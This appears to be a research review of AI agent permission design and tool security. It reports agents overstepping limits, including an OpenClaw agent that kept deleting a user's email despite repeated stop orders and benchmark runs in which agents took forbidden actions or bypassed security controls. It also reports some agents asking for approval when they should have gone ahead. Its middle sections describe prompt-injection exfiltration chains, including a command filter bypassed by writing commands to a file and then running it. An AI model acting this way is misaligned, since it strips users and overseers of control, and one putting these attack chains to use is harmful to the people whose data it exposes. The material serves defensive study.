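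No real money or messages were at stake and the average session took about 11 minutes, so the trial is weak evidence of how often people would approve a real purchase or deletion. It is more useful for comparing the designs, because everyone saw the same actions and descriptions. But the designs differed in several ways at once, including when people made decisions and how many prompts they saw, so the trial cannot show which difference mattered.

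Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment. This does not seem to have caused the result, since the gaps were slightly larger among the 94 people from the original sample, at 25.0 and 19.0 percentage points. However, only 16 of those 94 had used standing rules.

Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control. A company that tests its permission screens only by asking users how they feel could therefore miss a large difference in what the agent can do.

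### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue, in which people approve prompts by reflex, is a likely risk over months of use, but it does not explain the results of this trial. The group with the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreaching actions and let about 94% of the requested actions run, so its members were clearly distinguishing between the two.

Members of the standing-rules group spent slightly longer on each prompt than members of the group that approved every action: about 9 seconds (3,415 seconds for 381 prompts) versus about 8.

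When approving each action, Yan's participants did much better than the developers in Anthropic's test, but the participants read plain descriptions such as "Read your private messages", while the developers read computer commands. The two tests differ in too many ways to show how much the wording helped.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect reflexive approval. Its draft framework sorts agents into tiers of autonomy, one of which requires a person to approve every important action. An agent qualifies for that tier only if its records show that reviewers take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the framework classifies the agent in a more autonomous tier, regardless of its settings.

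The framework also suggests occasionally giving reviewers a harmless but incorrect proposal, which the software blocks before it takes effect. The bank can then measure how many of these mistakes reviewers catch. A household product could use a similar test, although users might dislike fake requests from their own assistant.

Narrower rules could reduce the number of prompts. Yan suggests that if a user repeatedly approves messages to the same person, the assistant could offer a rule that allows messages to that person and keeps asking about new recipients. For reversible actions, it could show a short countdown and proceed unless the user cancels. A permission screen could also show an estimate of how many prompts an "ask" rule would cause before the user chooses it.

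### Twelve classes of action for banks

Hsu and colleagues also rank actions mainly by how hard they are to reverse. They propose twelve classes for financial services:

| Class | Example | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Look up transactions | Not applicable |
| 2. Analyze | Run a simulation | Not applicable |
| 3. Draft for a person | Write a memo | Fully |
| 4. Recommend | Suggest how to handle a case | Fully |
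| 5. Write internally | Add a note to a case | Yes |
| 6. Submit internally | Close a case | Partly |
| 7. Communicate externally | Notify a customer | With difficulty |
| 8. Transact within limits | Block a card | Partly |
| 9. Move funds | Release a wire transfer | No |
| 10. File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | No, and it has legal effect |
| 11. Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | No, and it increases other risks |
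| 12. Delegate | Give credentials to another agent | It extends what agents can do |

The order also reflects how serious the consequences are. Blocking a card ranks above notifying a customer even though it is easier to reverse.

A bank would list the tool classes that each agent may and may not use, then compare the list with the agent's actual credentials. If an agent's list excludes moving funds but its credentials allow transfers, the bank has found a mistake without testing the model. Groups of agents need a separate check, because one agent could retrieve data, another prepare a transaction and a third submit it, together completing an action that none could perform alone.

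Reading is in the lowest class, so a tool that reads a bank balance would rank below one that drafts a memo. Hsu and colleagues record the sensitivity of the data separately, and warn that sensitive data can make a read-only agent much riskier. Their framework does not cover data leaks through security flaws, so the ranking of reading doesn't account for them. Such a leak may be the main danger for an assistant that can also browse the web.

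The household assistant's email tool would be in class 7, and its ordering tool would be in class 8 or 9, depending on whether the user can cancel an order. The scale is for banks, so it has no class for the thermostat. It also has no separate class for deletion, so a developer who used the scale for a home assistant would have to add both classes.

### Magentic-UI's judge

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, decides just before each action whether to ask the user for approval. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Magentic-UI* that the developer first marks every kind of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling a page never does. Clicking a button might do almost anything, so a language model judges each click.

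The judge requires approval if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Could the action affect the user's safety or security?
- Could it cause changes that are permanent or hard to undo?
- Does it affect privacy, the integrity of data or important system settings?
- Could it have a significant effect on other people or organizations?

If the judge is unsure, it should require approval. Its instructions list submitting a form, sending an email, making a purchase and typing sensitive information as examples of actions that need approval, and an ordinary web search as an example of one that doesn't.

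Unlike Yan's classifier, the judge is given the particular action and what led to it, so it can distinguish a click that opens a menu from one that places an order. But that history may include text from a web page, which could influence the judge as well as the agent. The fixed "always" category is safer in this respect because no text can change it.

The examples also conflict. One requires approval for code that creates files the user has not approved, while another allows file creation without approval. Each is reasonable in some situations, but the judge has to work out which one applies.

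### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google require

OpenAI used similar criteria for Operator, its 2025 browser agent. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes sorting actions by how much harm they could cause and how easily someone could reverse it. As of December 2026, OpenAI's guidance for developers whose agents operate a browser or computer has three levels:

- **The user takes over** for the final step of changing a password and for bypassing a browser's safety warning.
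- **The agent asks immediately before acting** when it deletes data, sends a message, completes a financial transaction, or changes permissions or system settings.
- **The original request can be enough** for logging in to a site the user named, uploading a file, or moving or renaming one.

Under these rules, an agent told to "tell my sister" something must ask again before sending the message. The automated reviewer in Yan's trial instead allowed all three messages that the user had requested. Asking again gives the user a chance to catch a wrong recipient or an embarrassing sentence, but it adds a prompt to almost every task that involves other people.

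OpenAI tries to limit the interruptions by having the agent do all the safe work first and combine several clearly defined actions into one request. It also tells developers to enforce the rules in their own software, because a model's request to act is not permission from the user.

Anthropic prohibits some actions that OpenAI allows with approval. As of late August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* bars the browser agent from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting files and messages, even if the user agrees. The agent must get explicit permission before changing permission settings, granting authorizations or entering potentially sensitive information.

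Sending messages is on neither list, so approval depends on the mode the user has chosen. In manual mode, Claude asks before each action. In automatic mode, it reviews its own actions and asks only when necessary, and in the least restrictive mode it does not pause. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* lists automatic approval as the default in the newer side panel. The permissions guide advises users to watch closely or consider manual mode when an agent sends messages in their name.

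The guide is also inconsistent about the least restrictive mode. It says that Claude doesn't pause for approval in that mode, but also that some actions need explicit permission in every mode. Users would have to test the product to find out which statement applies.

Google's browser agent hands control back to the user for actions such as finalizing payments, accepting terms of service and creating accounts, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. The agent also aims to ask before it sends messages, changes data, submits forms, schedules events or opens sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes similar rules for the Android version, which also aims to ask before changing a delivery address.

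According to 9to5Google, Chrome uses a fixed list to identify sensitive sites. A persuasive web page cannot change that list, but any site Google has left out is not protected by it. The safeguard is weaker for purchases and messages, where the agent itself "will try to pause".

Developers who build their own agents with Gemini get different controls. As of September 2026, Google offered them seven built-in safety categories, including payments, communications, account creation and changes to data. Developers can turn some of these off. Google also provides sample instructions for the model to ask before opening health, financial or government records, but a model can fail to follow them.

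### Where the scales disagree

The table compares what each scale or set of rules means for three kinds of action that are not obviously dangerous. The classes for banks measure risk but do not determine which actions need approval.

| Scale or rules | Reading private data | Drafting | Reversible changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan's trial | The user's rule for private data applies | Runs automatically | Calendar changes run automatically, but moving an email to the trash counts as deletion |
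| Hsu and colleagues | Lowest class, with data sensitivity recorded separately | Fully reversible | Low or middle class |
| Magentic-UI | Needs approval if it affects privacy | Needs approval if the agent types sensitive information | Depends on the developer's setting or the judge |
| OpenAI's developer guidance | No specific rule for reading, and the request can authorize a login | Needs approval before typing sensitive data into a form, unless the user already approved that use | The request can authorize moving or renaming a file, but system settings always need approval |
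| Claude in Chrome | Needs approval to open a financial site | Needs approval before entering sensitive information | Depends on the mode |
| Gemini in Chrome | Needs approval to open highly sensitive financial or health sites | No specific rule | Needs approval to change data or schedule an event |
| Google's sample instructions | Needs approval for health, financial and government records | The agent fills in everything, then asks before submitting | Needs approval for some, such as moving data between systems |

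Google's sample instructions treat a form as private until the agent submits it, whereas OpenAI counts typing as sending, because a web page can read text before anyone presses "submit". OpenAI's rule is safer on an unfamiliar site, but it would cause needless prompts in a notes app that stores text only on the user's computer. A developer therefore needs to know where a draft goes as well as whether the agent has sent it.

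Claude and Gemini control the reading of private data by asking the user when the agent opens a sensitive site. This produces fewer prompts than asking about every page, but it may miss private data on an ordinary site, such as a medical result in an email inbox. Yan's data-sensitivity label covers the inbox as well, but using it means asking about many routine messages.

These differences would have changed the result of Yan's trial. Anthropic's prohibitions would have stopped the travel insurance, the lounge pass and the deletion of the timesheet, even if the user approved them. They would also have stopped the airport ride that the user had requested. OpenAI's rules would have allowed all four actions with approval, so the outcome would have depended on how carefully the user read each prompt. Gemini in Chrome would have required confirmation before changing the calendar, a change that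 nobody in the standing-rules group had to approve.

Handing the final step to the user, as Google does for payments, is a compromise between these approaches. The agent can still find the ride and fill in the details, but the user has to complete the purchase on the seller's page. That takes more effort than pressing "allow" and gives the user another chance to notice the price. This approach does not work when the user is asleep or away, which is when an agent that waits for a lower price would be most useful.

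## Finding the tools that untrusted data can reach

To apply NVIDIA's test, a developer has to know both what a tool can do and whether untrusted text could influence it. Often the only information available is the server's own description. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* that 3,007 of the 18,770 servers in MCP's official registry (16%) run remotely and provide neither source code nor a package to download. Their program, MCPSEC, reads only each tool's name, description and input format, and predicts where an indirect prompt injection could enter.

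### How MCPSEC works

A description limits what the program behind it can be. A tool that returns the comments on an issue has to pass on text from whoever wrote them, however its author programmed it. MCPSEC builds on this in four steps, and a person carries out the fifth:

1. **Identify outside data sources.** A language model lists the services and data stores that the tools probably use. It includes doubtful ones on purpose, because overlooking a source is worse than checking one too many.
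2. **Build paths.** The model predicts which way data moves through each tool, whether a stranger could have written it, and how much the tool changes it. Ordinary software assembles these predictions into paths and checks that each one connects a stranger's text to the tool's output.
3. **Score the risk.** The model gives each path four labels.
4. **Write a plausible chain of events.** This covers who the attacker is, where they could leave text, how the tool would retrieve it and how much of it would survive.
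5. **Test the chain.** Someone with access to the server or its code checks whether the prediction is right.

The four labels are:

| Label | Question | Highest risk | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload fidelity | How much of the original text survives? | All of it | A summary or reduced version |
| Attacker controllability | Who can write to the source? | Anyone, without an account | Only someone with local access |
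| Semantic expressiveness | Could the output contain an instruction? | Free text | An ID or a fixed option |
| Sanitization | Does the tool remove instructions? | No defense | Effective filtering or redaction |

A bank balance scores low on expressiveness because a number cannot contain instructions for the agent. Comments on a public issue score high on fidelity and expressiveness, and medium on controllability if commenting requires an account.

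### How well the predictions hold up

The researchers ran MCPSEC with GPT-5.4 on 177 tools from 20 popular servers, and it flagged 143. At least two of the paper's authors then reviewed each flagged tool. Working from the same descriptions, they found the data source plausible for 96.5% of these tools and the chain of events plausible for 85.3%.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same labels and instructions but left out the path-building steps. This agentic baseline could revise its answers. It flagged 98 tools, and MCPSEC had flagged 97 of those too. On the 97 shared tools, the two systems agreed with the human labels this often:

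| Label | MCPSEC | Agentic baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Payload fidelity | 82.5% | 62.9% |
| Attacker controllability | 93.8% | 89.7% |
| Semantic expressiveness | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| Sanitization | 77.3% | 66.0% |
| Average | 86.6% | 77.3% |

MCPSEC's advantage is largest on fidelity and sanitization, which depend on following the data through the tool. Across all 143 tools, its average agreement was 83.6%.

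People and a program that read the same short description can agree and both be wrong. When the reviewers also read the source code, they still considered 75.5% of the chains at least partly plausible, but average agreement on the three labels they rescored fell from 82.5% to 66.4%.

Most of the chains that failed did so by accident, for example because the tool returned only an ID or a count, or rewrote the text for reasons unrelated to security. Deliberate protection was rare, and 132 of the 143 tools did no filtering. When the reviewers ran the tools, 104 returned outside text in a form that could carry an instruction.

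### Confirmed vulnerabilities

To test the tools without endangering other people's agents, the researchers first planted a harmless code word in an issue, message or page they controlled. If a tool returned the code word, they replaced it with attack text inside their own copy of the server, so the attack text never appeared on a public service.

They confirmed 95 vulnerable tools this way. MCPSEC had flagged 94 of these and the baseline had flagged 81. A tool counted as vulnerable if the attack text reached its output in usable form, whether or not a model would have obeyed it.

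Twelve of the baseline's 14 misses were in workplace services such as GitHub and Slack. For example, the baseline classified fetching a user profile as a trusted operation, whereas MCPSEC examined each field in the result, including a biography that the profile's owner can edit.

A program that flagged all 177 tools would have found all 95 confirmed vulnerabilities, so finding 94 is not impressive by itself. MCPSEC flagged 46 tools that the baseline did not, but only 13 or 14 of them were confirmed to be vulnerable. With two other models, MCPSEC found all 95 but flagged 154 and 164 tools. Some of the unconfirmed tools may also be vulnerable, since Zhang and colleagues could not test every tool safely.

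MCPSEC is therefore most useful for deciding which tools to examine first. Only one of the 34 tools it left out had a confirmed vulnerability, and the analysis cost an average of $1.65 per server.

### Tools that only write

MCPSEC is weaker on tools that only write or click. In 11 cases, it assumed that someone with an account could plant text, but the reviewers saw no plausible way for the tool to return that text. These disagreements were more common for write-only tools, such as one that clicks a button and may return only a confirmation.

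Such a tool is rarely a source of untrusted data, but it may be the sink an attacker wants to reach. MCPSEC looks for sources, so developers need another way to find sinks.

Some tools that appear only to write also return text. For example, when someone renames a user group with a Slack tool for updating groups, the tool may return the group's existing description, which another person could have written. The source code supported this prediction, but the researchers could not run the tool without a paid workspace and the right permissions.

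### Finding the sinks

SPELLSMITH looks for sinks. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, base it on three questions about each tool:

- Does it have a high-risk capability, such as opening files, running commands or making network requests?
- Which inputs could carry tainted data, such as a file path, a web address or a database query?
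- What known kinds of weakness could result if that data reached the capability?

For example, a tool that converts web pages to Markdown makes network requests, and the web address it receives is the tainted input. An attacker might supply the address of an internal page that only the server can reach. The Markdownify server had this flaw, and a user pointed out that people could still bypass the first patch.

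SPELLSMITH can miss risks that a tool's description doesn't reveal. Shi and colleagues collected 1,856 tools from 100 servers and found that 65% of the descriptions covered only the tool's basic function, while 7% mentioned a security restriction. The researchers present the answers as an estimate of risk, not proof of a vulnerability.

SPELLSMITH also adds warnings to the descriptions and makes the model reconsider each call. With GPT-4o, this reduced the success rate of malicious prompts from 56.61% to 0.04%. But a deliberately incorrect warning with the same reconsideration reduced it to 0.17%, so the result is weak evidence that SPELLSMITH identifies the right risks. All 792 test prompts were malicious, so the test didn't measure how many ordinary requests the warnings would block.

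### Checking the source code

Source code can reveal capabilities that a description leaves out. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a program that searches code and descriptions for signs of risky operations. The program can also run the server in a sandbox and record which files, commands and network connections it uses. A developer can compare the results with what the tool needs. For example, a tool that reads financial reports needs access to one folder, not the whole disk.

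The code search missed all seven JavaScript servers in a test because it supports only Python. It can also miss disguised or indirect operations, and it can flag harmless code that contains a suspicious word. In sandbox runs, the program detected risks in all nine servers tested, but all nine were vulnerable by design, so the test doesn't show whether it can distinguish a safe server from a dangerous one. Five of the servers received the same risk score, although their flaws ranged from prompt injection to outdated packages.

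*Unsafe by Flow* (2026) describes a more thorough method, which follows data through the code from a tool's inputs to sensitive operations and from outside content to the tool's output. The researchers scanned 15,452 servers and manually confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 of them. This method can find sources and sinks, but it cannot examine a remote server whose code is private.

### Sorting tools by whose data they touch

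Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, and their colleagues use three groups that a developer could assign by hand:

- **Trusted retrieval** tools read data that the user's own system controls, such as contacts and drafts.
- **Untrusted retrieval** tools read data that outsiders can influence, such as emails and attachments.
- **Action** tools change or send something.

The groups are easy to apply but can miss exceptions. A saved draft may quote a stranger's email, and the Slack tool would count as an action even though it can return someone else's text.

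Agent-Sentry uses the groups while the agent runs. It compares each action, and the origin of its inputs, with patterns from earlier runs, and sends the few unclear cases to a language model. On its own benchmark, it blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs. On tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn that it had not learned from, it blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of legitimate runs. Users in those tasks specify less and leave the agent to get more details from the content it reads, which makes a normal action look like an attack.

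Agent-Sentry relies on the agent's model to report where each value came from. Software checks some of these reports against the original text, but a manipulated model could still misreport an origin. An attack that closely resembles normal work, such as a realistic fake invoice, may also get through. Agent-Sentry does not try to stop attacks that change only the agent's answer, because they involve no action to block.

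### Three tools in one session

Suppose an agent helps a programmer with three tools. Someone who reviews them one at a time might write:

| Tool | Could a stranger have written the result? | What the tool can do |
|---|---|---|
| Read public issues | Yes | Changes nothing and sees nothing private |
| Search private files | No | Changes nothing, but returns private text |
| Send a message | No, it returns only a confirmation | Speaks for the user |

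Together these tools form the lethal trifecta, but each looks acceptable alone. MCPSEC would probably flag only the first tool, and SPELLSMITH only the other two. Neither result describes a path from the issue to a leaked file.

Reviewing the tools together means considering the order in which the agent might use them. If it uses each tool once, there are six possible orders:

| Order | What a malicious issue could do |
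|---|---|
| Issues, files, message | Choose which private text to find, then send it to a stranger |
| Files, issues, message | Send a stranger the private text the agent has already found |
| Issues, message, files | Send an unwanted message without text from the files |
| Files, message, issues | Nothing, because the agent has already sent the message |
| Message, issues, files | Nothing, for the same reason |
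| Message, files, issues | Nothing, for the same reason |

Two of the six orders can leak private files. In the second, the issue does not affect the file search, so a reviewer who looks only for a path from the issue through the search would miss the leak. It is safer to check what the model has already read by the time it can send a message.

An agent at NVIDIA's highest autonomy level could choose either order. In either case, fixing the recipient in advance, as with the household assistant's email, would stop the message tool from sending the files to a stranger.

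Products such as Antigravity, Google's programming tool, have had the same combination. Willison describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor in which hidden text in an online guide led Antigravity's agent to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out through a browser.

### Searching for chains automatically

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of joint review with a program called SCAN-MCP. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, it uses a language model to assess whether the first could supply data to the second or make its use possible. Software then searches for chains of up to four tools that start with untrusted input and end with an operation that affects the server or the network.

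Three tools require six such judgments, and 22 tools require 462. At the cost the researchers measured, 462 judgments come to about 19 cents.

In a sample of 100 servers, SCAN-MCP reported 20 chains, and the researchers reproduced 19 of them in a sandbox. The last tool in each of the 19 chains never produced the same effect when they tried it by itself. SCAN-MCP found none of the 19 when they turned off the comparison between tools.

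One chain combined a tool that writes files with a tool that runs commands. The second tool rejected dangerous commands, but it checked only the command itself, not the contents of any file the command would run. An agent could therefore use the first tool to write dangerous commands to a file and the second to run that file.

The 19 chains came from only nine servers, so they are weak evidence of how common such chains are. SCAN-MCP's filters also discard some real problems. Without the filters, the researchers confirmed eight more chains, but they had to check 96 reports instead of 20.

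SCAN-MCP also examines only one server at a time. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes an attack this misses, involving one server that fetches web pages and another that converts local files to Markdown. A malicious page can lead the agent to read a private file with the second server and send it out through the first.

Invariant Labs' *toxic flow analysis* (2025) covers all the servers a user has installed. It labels each tool by how trustworthy its content is, how sensitive its data is and whether it could carry data out, then scores the possible sequences of tools. The company's announcement gives no accuracy figures. An incorrect label could hide a dangerous path, just as it could in a manual review.

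### Running tools together

Most of these methods assume that a tool's description is honest. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) examines what happens when one of an agent's tools is malicious.

The analyzer Chord creates a malicious companion for each tool it tests. The companion is described as helping with the original tool, such as by preparing its input or checking its output. Chord then gives an agent both tools and a suitable task, and checks whether the agent uses the companion. If it does, Chord tests whether the companion can collect private data or change the results.

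The agent used the companion with 50 of the 66 tools tested. The companion could collect data in 48 cases and corrupt information in 45. A tool counted as susceptible if the attack worked at least once in five attempts, with the companion placed either before or after the original tool. The main tests used GPT-4o, so the rates may differ for newer models.

Chord can miss ordinary prompt injection through a tool that is not itself malicious. Li and colleagues also ran only 66 of the 281 tools they collected, because many of the rest needed paid accounts or a complex setup.

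The study shows that a tool description from an unknown supplier is untrusted data, and the model reads it before it calls any tool. MCPSEC and SPELLSMITH would both accept a companion's false description as evidence of what the tool does.

### A procedure for reviewing an agent's tools

Together, these methods suggest the following procedure:

1. **List every tool the agent can use in one session.** Include all servers, built-in tools and any memory that lasts between sessions. Treat descriptions from unknown suppliers as untrusted.
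2. **Find the sources.** For each tool, check every field it can return and ask who could have written it. Use MCPSEC's four labels to decide which sources matter most, and include tools that seem only to write.
3. **Find the sinks and the private data.** Record what each tool can change, send or reveal. Note which inputs would be dangerous in a stranger's hands, such as a recipient, a file path or a web address.
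4. **Compare the description with the program.** Read the code if it is available, or run the server in a sandbox. Remove any access the tool doesn't need.
5. **Review the tools together.** For each sensitive tool, ask what untrusted text and private data the model could already have read when it makes the call. Look for paths that cross from one server to another.
6. **Write down each plausible path.** Name the person who could plant the text, the tool that would read it and the action that could follow.
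7. **Test the path safely.** Put a harmless code word in an account you control and see whether it reaches the model. Keep any attack text inside an isolated copy of the system, and don't test actions that you cannot undo.
8. **Break the path.** Remove a tool, fix the dangerous input, or move the private data to a separate session. If none of these is practical, track labels while the agent runs or require approval for the sensitive action.
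9. **Repeat the review when anything changes.** A new tool can complete a path that did not exist before, and a supplier can change a description after the first review.

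## Agents that exceed their authority without an attacker

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent running on OpenClaw to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it started deleting her email anyway. Nobody had attacked the agent, so keeping untrusted data away from a sensitive tool may not be enough to make it safe.

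Willison reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshot. She asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then told it to stop three times in the next three minutes. It kept going, and she had to run to her computer to end it. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same workflow had succeeded for weeks in a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which software shortens the earlier conversation to fit within the amount of text the model can read. According to Yue, this removed her instruction to wait.

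Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the irreversible loss of more than 200 emails. The commands in the screenshot refer to moving older mail to the trash, except for messages on a list to keep, so "entire" and "irreversible" may both be too strong.

Simple taint tracing might have caught this deletion, but for the wrong reason. The agent had just read strangers' email, so the software would have marked the run as tainted and asked Yue before deleting anything. FIDES, which hides the text of emails from the planner, might have allowed the agent to delete everything before a certain date, because no stranger's text influenced that decision. If Yue had asked the agent to tidy a folder of her own notes, neither method would have intervened.

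Yue's instruction to wait was only text in the conversation, whereas a rule in the surrounding software would have survived compaction. Her request also didn't require permission to delete emails. If the agent had had read-only access until she approved its suggestions, it could have made the same mistake without deleting anything.

### The authorization contract

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents exceed their authority, which a single incident can't show. The benchmark is based on the legal idea of agency and counts an unauthorized action as a failure even if it does no other harm.

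Each task has an authorization contract with three parts:

- **The instruction** is what the user asks the agent to do.
- **The completion criteria** describe results that count as finishing the task.
- **The out-of-authorization actions** are particular actions that go beyond the request.

In one example, a user asks the agent to find out why a program will not compile and to consult an online forum. The agent completes the task if it reports the correct fix, but it has no authority to post on the forum through the user's account. In the run the researchers describe, it posts a reply containing sensitive code and then reports the correct fix.

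A run counts as complete if it meets at least one criterion, and as exceeding authority if it includes at least one of the listed actions. The benchmark's main result is the share of all runs that exceed authority.

### How the benchmark works

The researchers began with 44 cases of agents exceeding their authority, which they found in news reports, online forums, research papers and legal or policy documents. They turned each case into a task, then created 242 more by changing the setting, the possible harm or the pressure on the agent. The resulting 286 tasks cover ten areas, including travel, finance, healthcare and software development.

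Every task puts some pressure on the agent to overstep. In 168 tasks the pressure is benign, meaning that nobody is attacking the agent. For example:

- The instruction does not make clear where the task ends.
- An expired instruction in the agent's memory still seems to apply.
- The permitted method takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut.
- A large amount of material makes the agent lose track of an early limit, much as Yue described.

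The other 118 tasks contain a malicious instruction or a forged approval.

The tests run in a sandbox that blocks neither the permitted method nor the forbidden action. A language model plays the user and replies only when the agent contacts it. It accepts proposals that stay within the request and rejects the forbidden action if the agent proposes it, but it does not warn the agent in advance.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that runs a model and its tools). This gave 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 configurations and 286 × 24 = 6,864 runs.

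### How often agents exceeded their authority

Agents exceeded their authority in 1,315 runs, or 19.2%. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 at high effort, both in OpenAI's harness. These are the results for each model across all three harnesses:

| Model | Tasks completed | Exceeded authority, low effort | Exceeded authority, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
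| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1% | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 94.8% | 24.1% | 23.2% |
| All | 92.2% | 19.3% | 19.1% |

More reasoning made almost no difference overall, partly because its effects on different models canceled out. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less at high effort and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more, and both changes were statistically significant. Developers therefore can't assume that a higher reasoning setting will make an agent more careful.

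The harness also mattered for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in about 14% of runs in two harnesses but in 18.9% in the third, Anthropic's. The harnesses differ in their instructions, tools and handling of long conversations, so the test can't show which one was responsible.

Agents exceeded their authority at similar rates whether or not they finished the task: in 19.1% of completed runs (1,209 of 6,327) and 19.7% of incomplete ones (106 of 537). In one incomplete run, the user asked for a quarterly target in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file, then ran out of steps. It changed nothing, so a developer who scrutinized only tools that write would have missed the problem.

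The agents did not reliably hold back when an action could cause harm, either. The researchers compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would directly harm someone's safety, privacy, money or other interests. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it was harmful and 20.8% when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the whole benchmark, 834 runs (12.2%) involved a directly harmful overstep. The other 481 oversteps, such as reacting to the user's own code proposal without being asked, did no direct harm.

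A single success is also weak evidence that an agent will succeed again. The researchers ran 30 tasks three times in every configuration. Agents completed the task within their authority in 75.7% of runs, but did so all three times in only 63.6% of cases. In 24.3% of cases, they overstepped at least once.

### Ordinary pressure and malicious instructions

Another comparison used 87 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the pressure was benign or malicious:

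| Model | Exceeded authority under benign pressure | Exceeded authority under malicious injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.4% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.1% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.6% | 16.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.7% | 24.9% |
| All | 23.5% | 17.6% |

The rate was higher under benign pressure for every model, and the overall difference was statistically significant. This may be because developers train models to resist planted instructions, while an old note or a convenient shortcut looks like part of the task.

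Attackers may still be at least as dangerous as ordinary confusion, because the malicious tasks used fixed text, whereas a real attacker can try again with different wording. All 286 tasks include some kind of pressure, so there is no baseline for how often agents would take the same actions without it.

A "benign" run can still include untrusted data. Five of the 12 benign pressures come from the user's own instructions or settings, but the other seven come from the agent's surroundings, such as a message in which someone without authority makes a forbidden action sound reasonable. Taint tracing could flag some of the runs with those seven pressures. The comparison groups all 12 together, so it doesn't show how many runs taint tracing would have missed.

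### Agents that asked the user

Agents consulted the simulated user before finishing the task in 31.8% of runs. They exceeded their authority in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. After adjustment for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, the odds of agents exceeding their authority were 40% lower when they consulted the user.

This is an association, because the agents chose when to ask. A model that asks may also be more careful in other ways, and some tasks may both prompt more questions and give agents less reason to overreach. The researchers did not randomly require some agents to ask, which would have been a better test of whether asking prevents overreach.

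The timing of the questions is another reason for caution. In 68% (214 of 313) of the overstepping runs where the agent asked the user something, it asked only after the first forbidden action. An agent that deletes files and then asks whether to continue has asked too late. Counting only the questions asked before an overstep would bias the comparison the other way, because an agent that never oversteps has the whole run in which to ask.

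The simulated user also refused every forbidden action that an agent proposed. Real people are less consistent, as Yan's trial showed. Even if asking the user caused the difference, it would probably prevent less overreach in a real home or office than these figures suggest.

### What the 19.2% does not measure

The tasks that Zhang and colleagues chose don't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. The tasks come from cases in which agents had already failed, and each includes a pressure to fail again, so most everyday requests are probably easier. The sandbox also let agents take the forbidden action, whereas some real products would block it or ask for approval.

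Other features of the test could make the rate too low. The test counts only the actions listed in each contract, so an agent could exceed its authority in some other way and still pass. Runs lasted about five minutes at most, which leaves little time for an agent to lose track of an instruction as Yue's agent did.

A few tasks also depend on a phrase with two plausible meanings, only one of which the user intended. An agent that acts on the wrong meaning may exceed its authority under the benchmark's rules. The standard in the *Restatement of Agency* would be more lenient, because it takes into account what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants.

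Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the runs. One person labeled 100 of them without seeing the model's answers and agreed with it on completion in all 100 and on authorization in 97. Even if every error went in the same direction, a 3% disagreement rate would change the result by only about three percentage points. In one disputed run, a user asked the AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The person labeled this as outside the request, but the model labeled it as authorized.

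Models also did much of the work of writing the tasks, and the researchers later tested two of those models. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the lowest rate of overreach and the other, GLM 5.3, had the highest, so helping to write the tasks did not give both an advantage. Two people checked 35 of the 286 tasks and considered nearly all of those 35 well designed.

The benchmark is therefore better evidence that overreach occurs across different models and harnesses than of how often users will encounter it.

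### Acting without asking and asking needlessly

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied complaints from people who use agents. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, mostly about coding or AI development, and used a model to find 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way its user did not expect. Their taxonomy has 23 categories, six of which concern the limits of the agent's authority:

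| Type of failure | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Doing work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Taking a consequential action without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Bypassing a security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Asking when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |
| Acting outside its assigned role | 52 | 0.8% |
| Giving too much work or power to other agents | 42 | 0.6% |

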